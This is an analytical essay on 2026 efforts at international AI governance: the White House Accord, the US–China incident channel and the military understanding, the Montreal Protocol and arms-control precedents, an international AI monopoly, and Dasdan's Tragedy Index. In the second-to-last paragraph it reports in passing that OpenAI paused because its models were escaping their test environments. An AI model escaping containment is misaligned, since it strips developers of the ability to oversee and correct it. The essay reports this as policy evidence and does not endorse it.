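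On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

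The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the two countries to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the channel can work, both governments need to make their companies report incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to require a notice.

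Trump and President Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, according to VOA. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

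The understanding is a use limit and would be hard to check, because an officer who approves every target a machine suggests is still technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on the machine unless both sides define which decisions belong to people. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its written account of their meeting.

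Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin.

| Step in 2026 | What it contains | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | A request for tools to slow development if necessary | Preparation for a capability limit |
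| Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, September | Outside evaluators inside two companies | Exchange of information; Amodei also proposed a capability limit |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Regular talks and notices of dangerous incidents | Exchange of information |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Exchange of information between each company and its auditor |
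| Trump–Xi understanding, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | Use limit, unwritten |
| "Joint guardrails", November | No published terms | Unknown |

None of these steps limits how capable a model may be. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent stressed that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Export controls do limit capability, but the United States imposes them on China without accepting a limit itself.

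This pattern fits the idea that governments avoid limits that cost their companies money, since none of the agreed steps reduces sales much. But it fits Vaynman and Volpe's explanation equally well, because a shared capability limit would need much more inspection than a hotline or a promise about military decisions. It also fits the argument of Chris McGuire, a former American security official, that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder whatever the commercial stakes.

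Trump's position leaves little room for a shared limit. On the day he met Xi, he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

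### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have agreed before to phase out a profitable product. Companies used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase out CFCs almost completely by 1996.

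Substitutes made the agreement easier. The American company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, but only about 2 percent of its sales came from them. In 1986 it said it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The replacements cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without regulation. Once governments restricted CFCs, DuPont could sell the replacements instead, and it had an interest in its competitors facing the same restriction.

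The protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund financed by richer members. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

A cap on AI could copy some of this design. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement and give countries inside it cheap access to existing models. Companies could also sell specialised systems, such as those for drug research or driving, instead of more capable general ones. These would be partial substitutes, though some customers might not need anything better.

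DuPont, however, could have lost its whole CFC business and still kept about 98 percent of its sales, while Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from frontier models. Refrigerators also cool just as well with another chemical, but a specialised system cannot fully replace the next general model if customers want greater general ability. And CFCs gave no country a military advantage, so governments could think mainly about the health of their citizens and the profits of their companies.

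### Powerful weapons that lacked a substitute

AI's military value may be a greater obstacle to restraint than its commercial value. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

The best-known agreements largely fit this claim. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests. The INF Treaty banned certain land-based missiles, but the United States and the Soviet Union could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The 1972 limit on missile defence is a harder case, because no other weapon could shoot down an incoming warhead. But the available defences worked poorly, and both countries relied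 on the threat of retaliation instead.

"Ready substitute" is a flexible term, though. Something else can do part of the job of almost any weapon, so a supporter of the claim can usually find a substitute after governments have agreed to a limit. The claim would be easier to test if one could say beforehand what counts as a ready substitute.

Under an AI cap, the obvious substitute for new models would be the ones each side already has. An army could still use them to read intelligence reports or find software flaws. Whether they are enough depends on what governments expect from the next generation. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and a government that believes this will not accept an older model as a substitute.

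Emery-Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral option with a strong record for powerful military technology is non-proliferation combined with norms on use, which they call NPT+. Most countries would agree not to acquire the technology, and those that had it would accept rules on its use. This would leave the leading companies' sales largely intact, but it would not stop the race between the countries allowed to have the technology. The researchers also warn that non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons.

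### An international monopoly

Another option is an international monopoly, in which a single body would develop the most advanced AI. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on national programmes would, though it might weaken national sovereignty. Any large project outside the monopoly would be a violation in itself, as in the 1946 plan.

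A monopoly would also change who bears the commercial cost of restraint. It could license its models to companies in every member country, so customers would still get better products and governments could share the income. Since no company would have to be first to release a new model, the monopoly could spend more time on safety.

The transition would be much harder than in 1946, when no private company sold atomic power. The share sale and funding round of November 2026 valued Anthropic and OpenAI at about $2.75 trillion together, roughly 29 times what the United States plans to spend on nuclear forces in an average year. Governments would have to buy the companies, pay them to give up frontier development, or force them to stop without full compensation. They would also have to agree on who would control the monopoly, and disagreement over that defeated the Baruch Plan. Emery-Xu and colleagues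 conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or verified limits would be most feasible.

### Whether AI is the worst case for coordination

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that AI development meets all five conditions that together trap people in an outcome nobody wants: several independent actors, choices that harm others, an individual advantage in not cooperating whatever the others do, a better result for everyone if all cooperate, and serious obstacles to enforcement. On his "Tragedy Index", which scores how strongly each condition applies, coordinating on transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons or climate change.

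Dasdan sees the merging of economic and military motives as one reason AI is harder to control than earlier weapons. A country that restrains its AI companies gives up both income and power to its rival. His other reasons are that civilian AI is hard to separate from military AI, that AI lacks substitutes, and that barriers to entry are low.

His working paper is preliminary, was written with help from AI, and makes several doubtful assumptions. He considers verification impossible, but Harack and colleagues expect checks on data centres to become feasible after about five years of serious effort. Entry barriers are low for someone who downloads a model but very high for a developer training at the frontier. The Tragedy Index depends on scores for factors such as the difficulty of enforcement, which have no natural unit, so "orders of magnitude" suggests more precision than the method can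 provide.

Events in 2026 count against part of Dasdan's account. He wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but in 2026 OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic paused some of its work. In his framework, a developer always does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI evidently decided that it would do better to stop for a few weeks when its models were escaping from their test environments. But a developer that stops to repair its own systems benefits directly, so stopping is easier than giving up a safe and profitable model for the sake of everyone else.

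Dasdan's main real-world evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on regulating such weapons. This shows how quickly restraint can fail between countries that are already fighting. It is much weaker evidence about the United States and China, which are at peace and do business with each other's companies.
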